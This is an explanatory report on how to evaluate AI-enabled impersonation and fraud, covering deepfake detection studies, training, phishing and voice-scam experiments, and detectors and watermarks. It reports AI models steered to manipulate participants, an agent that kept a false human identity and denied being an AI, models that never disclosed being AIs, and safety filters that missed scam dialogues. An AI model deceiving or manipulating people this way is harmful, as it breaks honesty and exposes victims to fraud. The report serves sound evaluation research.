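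For still images, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a large web experiment with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyses the human results to compare people with AI models. The next table gives the human results of these studies and those for the ElevenLabs clones. All d' values except the one from Xue and colleagues are calculated from the average rates.

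| Medium and generator | Year of study | Correct answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones, ElevenLabs | 2025 | 61% of fakes, 67% of real | 0.7 |
| Video, Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 2026 | 62.5% overall | 0.7 |
| Video from text, Veo 3 | 2025 | 43% of fakes, 64% of real | 0.2 |
| Video from a still image, LTX Video | 2025 | 79% of fakes, 64% of real | 1.2 |
| Portraits, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 2026 | 85% of fakes, 86% of real | 2.1 |

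Viewers could barely distinguish the Veo 3 clips from real footage, but they did much better with LTX Video. Sarfraz and colleagues attribute the difference to the method of generation. But each method used a different model, so Veo 3 may have been the better generator. They also report that viewers generally tended to assume videos were synthetic, although their own figures imply that viewers answered "AI-generated" slightly less than half the time.

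The ChatGPT-4o portraits were much easier to classify than the faces Gray and colleagues made with the older StyleGAN3 generator, which shows that newer fakes are not always harder to detect. In Gray and colleagues' study, untrained participants with ordinary face recognition identified only about 30% of the fakes. They also scored below chance when they saw a real and a synthetic face side by side. Guessing would have given 50%, so they must have perceived some difference but taken it as a sign of the wrong face. ChatGPT-4o portraits may have a recognisable style that people have learned from seeing many examples.

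Tests that use portraits of invented people are also a poor measure of whether viewers can detect impersonation of real people. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* bases the conclusion in its title on celebrity pictures made with ChatGPT and DALL·E. The result may not apply to a private person such as the granddaughter.

Hardly any of these studies put the fakes in a setting that resembles a scam. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is an exception and uses the opening lines of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. People and generic Play.ht voices read the same scripts in calm and urgent tones. The 22 participants correctly labelled clips as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. The paper reports a d' near zero, but with equal numbers of human and synthetic clips, accuracy that far below 50% would normally give a negative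 d'. For five of the eight human clips, most listeners thought the speaker was an AI. Two people recorded these eight clips between them, so their reading styles may explain much of the result.

For text, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which participants mistook OpenAI's GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. To calculate d' for that task, an evaluator would also need to know how often participants mistook real people for machines.

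People's confidence only weakly predicts whether they are right. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy on both real images (0.16) and fakes (0.12). Xue and colleagues' participants predicted their number of correct answers well on average, but they overestimated their rank compared with other people by about 13 percentile points.

The newest generators in these experiments date from 2025, and developers have since released better ones. An evaluator should therefore repeat the experiment with the system under review instead of relying on results from an older system.

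### Does training help?

Training that makes people catch more fakes may only have made them more suspicious. Checking this requires their false-alarm rate as well.

Geissler and colleagues randomly assigned 1,200 people to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, then tested them on real and fake images, including some made with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. The most successful lesson described common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible reflections, with an example of each. People who took it identified 74% of the fakes, compared with 61% in the untrained group, but they also correctly identified fewer of the real images (80% compared with 84%).

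These averages imply that d' rose from 1.28 to 1.49, so discrimination improved. The criterion also fell from 0.35 to 0.09, meaning the trained group was more willing to call an image fake. That shift alone would have raised the share of fakes identified from 61% to about 71%, so greater suspicion may account for most of the 13-point gain.

The change on real images could be due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from a loss of about nine points to a gain of one. The test was therefore inconclusive, though Geissler and colleagues take it as support for their hypothesis that the lessons did not increase scepticism. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed significantly from the untrained group on fakes.

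In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson in 2024 on flaws in images from generators such as Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They report that the analysts' accuracy rose by nine points, mainly because they got better at recognising real photographs.

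This interpretation seems mistaken. Two groups of analysts saw the same two sets of images in opposite orders, and one group improved by ten points and the other by one. The nine points are the difference between those gains, and mostly reflect the sets' different difficulty. Averaging the two groups' gains cancels out that difference and gives an overall gain of about 5.5 points, with gains of roughly eight points on fakes and three on real photographs.

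The training still appears to have worked. In a separate signal detection analysis, which does average over the two orders, d' rose by 0.36 without a significant change in the criterion. This is fairly good evidence that the professionals became better at telling synthetic images from real ones, although the group was small and the images were from 2024.

Gray and colleagues' five-minute training is evidence of the same kind. It raised performance with StyleGAN3 faces above chance even when participants had to choose between two faces, a task in which greater suspicion can't explain an improvement. Written advice alone seems to do less. In an earlier experiment described by Gray and colleagues, people who received advice, with or without reminders, classified about 60% of synthetic and real faces correctly, compared with 51% for people who received none, but the difference was not statistically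 significant.

Training people to detect cloned voices, which matters most for the phone call, has less support. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers 12 minutes of recordings labelled as human or AI. For the better of two kinds of clone made with GPT-SoVITS, d', a measure of how well listeners told clones from human speech, rose from 0.27 to 0.34, not a significant change. With so few listeners, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

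The listeners' criterion changed significantly after training. The team suggests this may be because two thirds of the training recordings were synthetic, so listeners learned to answer "AI" more often. The listeners' brain responses to human and synthetic speech also began to differ after training, and the team sees this as a reason to try more specialised training.

Training people to spot particular flaws will become less useful as developers fix those flaws. A general warning that voices can be cloned does not go out of date, but it gives the grandfather no new way to tell a clone from his granddaughter. It could make him more like Listener B, who catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine calls.

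### How the laboratory differs from a phone call

Several features of these experiments make people seem better at detecting fakes than they are in ordinary life, so the results understate the danger. Most importantly, participants usually know that some items are fake, while someone answering a scam call may have no reason to think about voice cloning. Barrington and colleagues played participants two real and two synthetic examples before the second experiment, and they warn that people who are paying less attention to a voice may be easier to fool.

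Participants also work calmly. Sarfraz and colleagues let them replay clips as often as they liked, and Kamali and colleagues gave them unlimited time. A frightened man who hears what sounds like his granddaughter crying on the phone has neither advantage. The phone line also removes detail that might expose the cloned voice, and he can blame the line for anything that sounds odd.

Other features of these studies make people seem worse at spotting fakes than they are, which overstates the danger. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers generate several clips for each condition and keep the best, and Xue and colleagues screened theirs for realism. Selecting clips this way is reasonable for studying voicemails or videos posted online, but the results may underestimate how well people would detect a fake in a live call.

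Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that ElevenLabs clones could sound as real as human voices. But they had removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from both the cloned and human recordings, which took away some of the signs that could have shown listeners that a person was speaking.

Most experiments also leave out information that people would normally have. Both video studies removed the sound, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that video, audio and text together appear easier to detect than text or audio alone. Barrington and colleagues' clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. The researchers therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. The grandfather could also ask about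 something that only his granddaughter would know, which no listener in these experiments could do.

There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out, and adding a few points to an accuracy score can't correct for them, so it is better to remove as many as possible. For the cloned-voice call, an evaluator could recruit older adults together with relatives who agree to have their voices cloned. The older adults would hear short messages over an ordinary phone line, most from the real relative and a few from the clone or a similar-sounding stranger. The evaluator would ask only "Who is this?" and explain the cloning afterwards. The impersonation succeeds if a participant names the relative after hearing the clone, even if the participant adds that the relative seems to have a cold.

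## Experiments on whether people are deceived into acting

To learn what people would do, researchers have to ask them for something and record whether they comply. Testing whether people can spot a fake is not enough. A man who cannot tell a cloned voice from his granddaughter's may still refuse to send $2,000, while another may suspect a fake and pay anyway because he is afraid of being wrong.

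### Conditions, outcomes and odds

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to interact with the system under test or to join a control group that gets an alternative. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, wealth and suspicion, so a later difference in behaviour is evidence of the system's effect. The researchers choose in advance which outcome to measure, such as whether a participant tries to pay. At the end, they debrief the participants by telling them what was false and why.

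Researchers often report the result as an odds ratio. In the invented phone experiment, 10 of 200 people tried to pay after hearing a clone and 6 of 200 after hearing an actor. The odds of paying are 10 to 190 in the first group and 6 to 194 in the second. With a and b for the people who did and did not comply in the first group, and c and d for the same counts in the control group, the ratio is

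OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (10/190) / (6/194) = 1.70

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The researcher gets an approximate 95% confidence interval by dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)). Here the interval runs from 0.6 to 4.8, so the clone could have helped, hindered or made no difference.

The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages (5% / 3% = 1.67) when few people comply, but it is further from 1 than that ratio when many do, which can make an effect sound larger than it is.

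### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Google DeepMind used this design to test its language model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments, one for each combination of three countries (the UK, the US and India) and three domains (public policy, finance and health), with 10,101 people in total. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts, and excludes persuasion with sound reasons and evidence.

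Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or their preference between two food supplements. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges, while it pursued a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Under explicit steering, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it was given the goal but instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

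Participants then gave their opinion again and received two requests, one for a commitment in principle and one for money. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a non-profit. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a further $1 on the investment strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask for advice and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious. Participants learned this in a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz.

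A belief counted as strengthened if the participant moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale they already favoured. It counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint to the model's side. The table gives odds ratios comparing the model with the cards. Each cell lists the ratio for explicit steering first, then the ratio for non-explicit steering. Brackets mark ratios whose 95% interval includes 1.

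| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
| Commitment of money | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

The model appears far more effective in finance than elsewhere partly because the finance cards were so weak. Among participants who did not start out opposed to the model's goal, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of fewer people in finance (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%). The cards did the same for 17% in finance, 47% in policy and 58% in health. Akbulut and colleagues accept that strong cards may partly explain the model's poor result in health, where the cards were reviews from a focus group. They also suggest that the model's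 safeguards on health topics made it duller to talk to, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful there.

Talking to the model changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money. Finance was the only area where people who had talked to the model were significantly more likely to commit money (62% under explicit steering, against 52% with the cards). Even this does not clearly show that they followed the model's advice, because the count included everyone who staked the bonus on their own final strategy, whichever fund the model had promoted. The conversation may simply have made people more confident.

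### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's efficacy (its effect on people) from its propensity (how often it tries to manipulate them). To measure propensity, they had an LLM judge search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the policy participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

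One possible reason is that some cues backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Another reason is that the efficacy measure also counts honest persuasion. A model with good arguments can change minds without any of the eight cues, and Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which factual content was one of the main things that made chatbots persuasive.

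The team counted cues only in policy, so it is less certain that propensity and efficacy also diverge in other domains. In health, the model flipped significantly more beliefs when explicitly steered to manipulate than under non-explicit steering. The judge's accuracy is another source of doubt, since it was 95% on clear examples but 57% on a set chosen for difficulty. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, but the exact rates are less reliable. When a second language model played the participant, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%, which is another reason not to rely on simulated victims.

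All 12 tests for differences between countries were significant. Indian participants differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, for example, Indian participants made more commitments of both kinds, although their beliefs strengthened less often. But these tests pooled all the conditions, apparently including the cards, so they show that the three populations responded differently to the tasks, but not whether the model added more in one country than in another.

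The study is only indirect evidence about deceptive impersonation. It covers only text and tests the model as the manipulator, not as a tool that a deceiver uses to produce a voice or a letter. Participants also knew they were talking to an AI system. On 26 March, King (2026) warned in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind plans to extend the research to audio, video and images, and already uses such experiments to check its models against a threshold for harmful manipulation.

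### A week with two strangers

Many frauds depend on trust that takes longer than a five-exchange chat to build. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts the victim by text message for weeks, then steers them to a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much of this work language models could take over.

The researchers first interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, then senior colleagues took over to extract money. From late 2024 the researchers asked specifically about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers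 used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies. Nobody described a fully automated scam, partly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

The 87% comes from a single division, and the team found its interviewees through aid organisations, survivor networks and field contacts, so neither figure necessarily applies to the whole industry. The interviews also show that operators drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

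The team then ran a trial of the trust-building stage. Of the 32 people who enrolled, mostly from a university community, 10 withdrew and 22 finished. Participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that delayed its replies, made small typing errors and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

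The AI agent persuaded 46% of the participants, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also gave the agent higher trust scores (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about seven times in a thousand). They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one participant called its company "almost addictive".

The percentages correspond to about 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. If these were two separate groups, the odds ratio would be (10/12) / (4/18) = 3.75, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 14.8. The agent could have been no better than the human partners or many times better.

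But the same 22 people dealt with both partners, so the groups were not separate. People who installed both apps or neither don't show which partner was more persuasive, so a paired analysis uses only those who complied with one partner and refused the other. Gressel and colleagues report the two percentages but not how each person responded to both partners, and five patterns fit those percentages. The last column gives the p-value from an exact test for paired data.

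| Installed both apps | Only the AI agent's | Only the human's | Neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.18 |

If the partners were equally persuasive, each person who complied with only one of them would be equally likely to have chosen either. In the first row, all six chose the agent. The probability of all six choosing the same partner is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but by the usual 5% standard that is true only in the first row. Publishing four counts would show whether the difference is significant.

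The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app, which some participants may have preferred. The human partners took part as an ordinary work duty, without the months of practice or threats of violence that workers in scam compounds experience. Gressel and colleagues point out that real scammers would probably do better, so the agent's lead over them could be smaller or non-existent. The trial is reasonable evidence that an AI agent can keep up a false identity for a week and win some people's trust, but weak evidence that it does this better than a criminal.

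### Filters that looked for the wrong thing

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether safeguards would detect such conversations. They considered it unethical to send real scam dialogues to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, and ran three filters on them. None of the filters identified a scam. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%, but the team found that all these flags were mistakes. In one case, the OpenAI tool flagged a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment.

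Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, which are short and threatening. The other two filters flagged none of them, since they are designed to detect abusive language, not fraud. Their failure on romance-baiting was therefore predictable, and it is weak evidence of how a filter built to detect such scams would perform. The filters also judged each message separately, and friendly messages look innocent when read alone.

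A separate test checked whether models would disclose that they were AIs. The team gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 replies from these 2025 models disclosed that they came from an AI.

### What a click on a phishing email measures

A phishing email imitates a trustworthy message to trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. A spear phishing email is tailored to one person. Email is the easiest medium for testing whether people act on a deception, because researchers can count clicks without harming anybody.

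*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 112 people, in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on phishing emails written by GPT-4. For emails that people designed by hand using a set of psychological rules, 69% to 79% clicked.

Newer models appeared to close that gap. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent 101 people one of four kinds of email. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails tailored by human experts and fully automated tailored emails each got clicks from 54%, and automated emails with some human help got clicks from 56%. The team first released the results in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

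The increase from 12% to 54% shows the value of tailoring a message rather than of using AI, because human experts also reached 54%. This tie does not establish that the AI system equals an expert. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between them extends roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a large effect, which is suitable for the comparison with generic emails but not for comparing the system with the experts.

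A much larger experiment gives lower click rates and a different ranking. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,700 participants, using their email addresses to search the web for personal information. Tailored AI emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones, and Czybik and colleagues put the cost of tailoring at about $0.03 per email. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, the rates were 3.7% for generic emails written by a language model, 4.1% for generic emails written by people and 10.0% for the tailored AI emails. Emails that people tailored by hand had the highest rate, 24.2%, but went to only 100 recipients.

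Recruitment probably explains much of the difference between 54% and 10%. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up for a study and expected "targeted marketing emails", so they had reason to open the messages. They had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier for the system to find information about them.

Clicking a phishing link also doesn't always lead to a loss. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that modern security often prevents a click alone from compromising a computer, so the deceiver also needs a convincing website. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) used a better measure than clicks alone. Its tests on about 9,000 university employees over 11 months used the university's training system, which logs whether employees open an email,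 click on the link or enter their login details. According to the 2026 paper, the AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals.

There has been less research on older adults, a common target of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve of them (11%, 95% interval about 6% to 18%) clicked on a link. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

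The experiment had no group that received human-written emails, so it cannot show that AI made any difference. It also provides little evidence about which chatbot is most dangerous. Emails from Meta's model drew 8 clicks out of 91 and those from GPT drew none out of 33, but Carrier Management (2025) reports that the whole test used only nine emails from five chatbots. With so few emails, a capable model could have done badly because of a dull subject line.

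### Phone calls in cloned and synthetic voices

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent voice experiments. Each of 4,100 US adults heard a recording or read a transcript from one of 37 conditions. The scam calls ranged from a fake message about a Gmail account to a sister in distress. Across all the scams, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The figure was 36.1% for the distressed sister in a voice cloned with ElevenLabs.

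That number combines people who answered "yes" with those who were unsure, and all of them were predicting what they would do while listening calmly to a recording. A survey of this size could hardly have used the voice of each listener's own sister, so it did not test whether people recognize a loved one's voice. Each of the 37 conditions had only about 110 people, which gives an interval of roughly 28% to 45%.

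The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, gives an odds ratio of 5.33 for the sister scenario compared with a call about a MasterCard account. The ratio therefore combines the effect of the cloned voice with that of a more moving story. Human callers also did well with emotional stories, obtaining 24.1% with a grandmother scenario and 32.6% with a request for a donation. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. Voice quality may still matter, since *Digital Lyrebirds* describes experiments in which voice clones increased trust, especially when the audio was clearer.

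The experiment closest to the call to the grandfather is far smaller. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes staged scam calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a call in that voice from what looked like a trusted number. The combination was highly persuasive in getting people to comply, but with seven calls and no control group, the effect of the voice can't be separated from that of the familiar number. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, an earlier series of ten telephone experiments on 3,000 members of a university, found that a faked caller ID significantly increased the number of people who gave away their Social Security number.

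No published experiment seems to combine a live call in a relative's cloned voice, an actual request for money, and a control group called by a human impostor.

### Randomising the deceiver's tools

All of these experiments vary what the target sees or hears. A developer who wants to know whether a new product would help fraudsters can test this more directly with an uplift trial. Researchers randomly assign some would-be deceivers to use the product and the rest to do the same job with existing tools, then compare how many targets each group deceives.

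Suppose that 40 novices each have one evening to prepare and then make ten calls to volunteers (the figures are invented). Twenty of them get the voice-cloning product. If five of those 20 never make a usable clone, their failures stay in the results, because a product that novices cannot use gives them little uplift. An experiment that starts with a finished clone would leave out these failures.

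Each group makes 200 calls, but these give less information than 200 independent calls would, because a novice who lies well on one call will tend to do well on others. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two calls by the same novice, the effective number of calls is 200 / (1 + 9ρ). With ρ = 0.1, that is about 105. Recruiting more novices therefore improves the trial more than having each of them make extra calls.

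Published trials of this kind appear to be rare for fraud because researchers must deceive one group of participants and teach another to deceive, which will leave some of the second group better at deception. The trials also have to be large, because few targets comply. The spear-phishing experiment with 101 people comes close, because it compares emails by experts with emails by an AI system. However, the research team ran the system itself, so the experiment shows what skilled people can do with the tool rather than what novices can.

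An uplift trial should record time and money as well as success. Phishing Tackle reports that Czybik and colleagues' system took about 45 seconds per email, roughly nine times faster than a person. At equal success rates, a fraudster who sent nine times as many emails would have nine times as many victims.

How much money AI saves depends on whose labour it replaces. In the voice experiment, Heiding and colleagues estimate that human callers on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the six AI voice models would earn $1 to $3. But scam compounds do not pay US wages, and the insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study still found trafficked workers cheaper than AI.

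### Consent and the limits it sets

Telling participants that a scam call is coming puts them on their guard, but without that warning they have not fully agreed to it. Researchers have dealt with this conflict in several ways, each of which affects what they can measure.

Bhatti and colleagues told participants everything and played only the openings of scam calls, which contained no requests. This is the safest approach, but it measures whether people recognize a scam, not whether they act on it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cited serious ethical concerns about sending tailored emails to real targets and asked people to rate the emails instead. At the other extreme, the 3,000 people in the telephone experiments had no prior warning.

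In most of the experiments on action, people agree to take part in a study without being told exactly what it involves. Gressel and colleagues' ethics board allowed this because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging, telling participants the truth would have ruined the experiment, no design without deception could replace it, and participants would be debriefed immediately and could have their data deleted. The team also screened out people in severe distress, watched the messages for signs of trouble and prepared rules for stopping. It recorded no harm, though one participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

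Partial consent can bias the result in either direction. Heiding and Lermen think their older volunteers may have been unusually cautious because they knew about a study on emails and received several within days. Other volunteers may click because they want to be helpful. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) shows a way to measure part of the bias. Automated callers tried to extract made-up secrets that the researchers had given to participants, and four groups received progressively stronger warnings about telling strangers sensitive information. If people disclose much less as the warnings get stronger, an experiment with forewarned volunteers will understate the danger.

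Protecting vulnerable people has a similar drawback. Scammers look for lonely and trusting people, but a careful researcher excludes anyone the experience might hurt. An evaluator recruiting older adults for the staged calls could leave out those with heart disease or a recent bereavement. The caller would reveal the truth as soon as the grandfather agreed to pay or opened his banking app, and his granddaughter would then come on the line. The experiment would therefore stop just before the scenario's criterion, an instruction to the bank, and some people who agree to pay would have changed their minds before giving one.

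### Whether harmless stakes prove anything

One fair objection is that such substitutes prove little. Someone might install a free app out of politeness, or give up part of a bonus they had only just received, so neither act shows what the same person would do with $2,000 of savings.

The researchers largely concede the point about rates. Gressel and colleagues say that their 46% reflects trust that a deceiver could exploit, not a prediction of financial loss. They add that their participants were probably more comfortable with technology than typical victims, so other people may be at greater risk. Akbulut and colleagues reply that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. They also argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, so even a low-stakes effect is worth detecting.

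This argument supports comparisons better than it supports percentages. If a cloned voice obtains more small favours than an actor does, it may well obtain more large ones too, but the size of its advantage could change. In the manipulation study's policy experiments, about 40% of people under explicit steering signed the petition, against 34% of those who read the cards, while 15% and 12% donated. The gap was about seven percentage points for the petition and three for donations, which cost money, although the odds ratios were similar (1.34 and 1.25).

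Researchers could study this directly by also randomising the stakes, so that each participant could lose $1, $10 or $50 of their own bonus. If the clone's advantage over the actor held steady across the three amounts, it would be more reasonable to expect the same at $2,000.

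## Testing whether detection and labelling prevent the deception

Most of the experiments on action included no defences against the deception, but in ordinary use several may apply to a synthetic clip. Detectors look for traces of synthesis in the clip itself. A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in the sound, picture or text for software to find later. An origin record is a signed note inside the file about where the content came from, usually in the C2PA format, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A visible label marks the clip as synthetic for the viewer.

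| Defence | Basic test |
|---|---|
| Detector | Score real and synthetic clips, including some from generators absent from its training data |
| Watermark | Look for the mark in marked and unmarked files, before and after compression and reposting |
| Origin record | Check whether the record is still present and valid after each upload, and whether the software rejects forged records |
| Visible label | Randomly assign people to see labels or not, then compare their belief in fake and genuine items |

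### Detectors and newer fakes

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two fakes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two real items score 0.7 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in three of the four fake-real pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

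*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that detectors can perform much worse outside academic test sets. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or a deepfake-checking website. Nine open-source detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on the data from their original publications and 0.43 to 0.63 on the new material. The paper reports that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but the scores it lists for the three video detectors imply a fall of about 41%.

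Commercial detectors did better, with the best correctly classifying 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped decide some of the correct answers. When the team could not trace a recording to a reliable source, it labelled the recording fake only if people could hear signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

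After the team retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection, the best audio detector had an AUC of 0.92 on the rest, up from 0.58. Background music, which a fraudster could easily add, still lowered the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%.

Those fakes are now two years old. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine research detectors on 2,420 clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, along with 271 real videos. Every clip shows one person speaking, as in an official statement or a studio interview. The table gives AUCs for three of the detectors. The last two columns are for individual generators.

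| Detector | Older benchmark | All of DF26 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.2, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| GenD-PE | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The two detectors that did best on the older benchmark fell to 0.50 and 0.63 on the new clips, and no detector exceeded 0.70. PwTF-DVD's AUC of 0.27 on Google's Veo 3.1 clips is worse than guessing, because it usually rated them as more genuine than real footage. Reversing its scores would fix that but ruin its excellent result on Wan 2.2, and someone checking an unknown clip does not know which generator made it.

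All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations, so old training data could explain much of the failure. Shykula and colleagues checked this by retraining GenD-PE on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. On the kinds of scene left out of the retraining, its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 for Veo 3.1 but stayed at about 0.70 for Kling 3.0. When they retrained it on clips from LTX 2.3 instead, it became slightly worse on average. Developers can therefore update a detector by retraining it, but they can't rely on clips from one new generator to make it work on others.

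Detectors can still find traces that people miss. Viewers in the same study recognised only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 animated from a still picture, while three detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same clips.

The clips in *DF26* are silent, so the results don't directly apply to voice clones. In the *RVCBench* tests of voice clones, the detectors' performance varied about as widely from one generator to another. Shykula and colleagues also gave every clip the same length, resolution and file format. This avoids the differences in compression and resolution that, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), distorted the results of GenImage, a large image benchmark. But tests on clips in a uniform format don't show how well detectors work after people repost a clip. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* also describes a benchmark from the identity-checking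 company Sumsub in which simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors.

### Marks that have to survive the journey

Watermarks don't become obsolete as generators improve, because they don't depend on the generator making mistakes. But they have to survive changes to the file. Resizing and re-encoding are a normal part of making and sharing deepfakes, as Gazis and colleagues point out, so a deceiver can damage a watermark without trying to.

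To test whether a watermark survives sharing, an evaluator could send 1,000 watermarked clips and 1,000 genuine recordings through the same channels, such as a messaging app, a social media upload, a screen recording and a phone call. In an invented example, the software finds the watermark in 990 of the marked clips before they are sent, 900 after the upload and 500 after the phone call. The developer might advertise a 99% detection rate, but the relevant rate for the call to the grandfather is 50%. The evaluator can use the genuine recordings to measure how often the software finds a watermark that isn't there.

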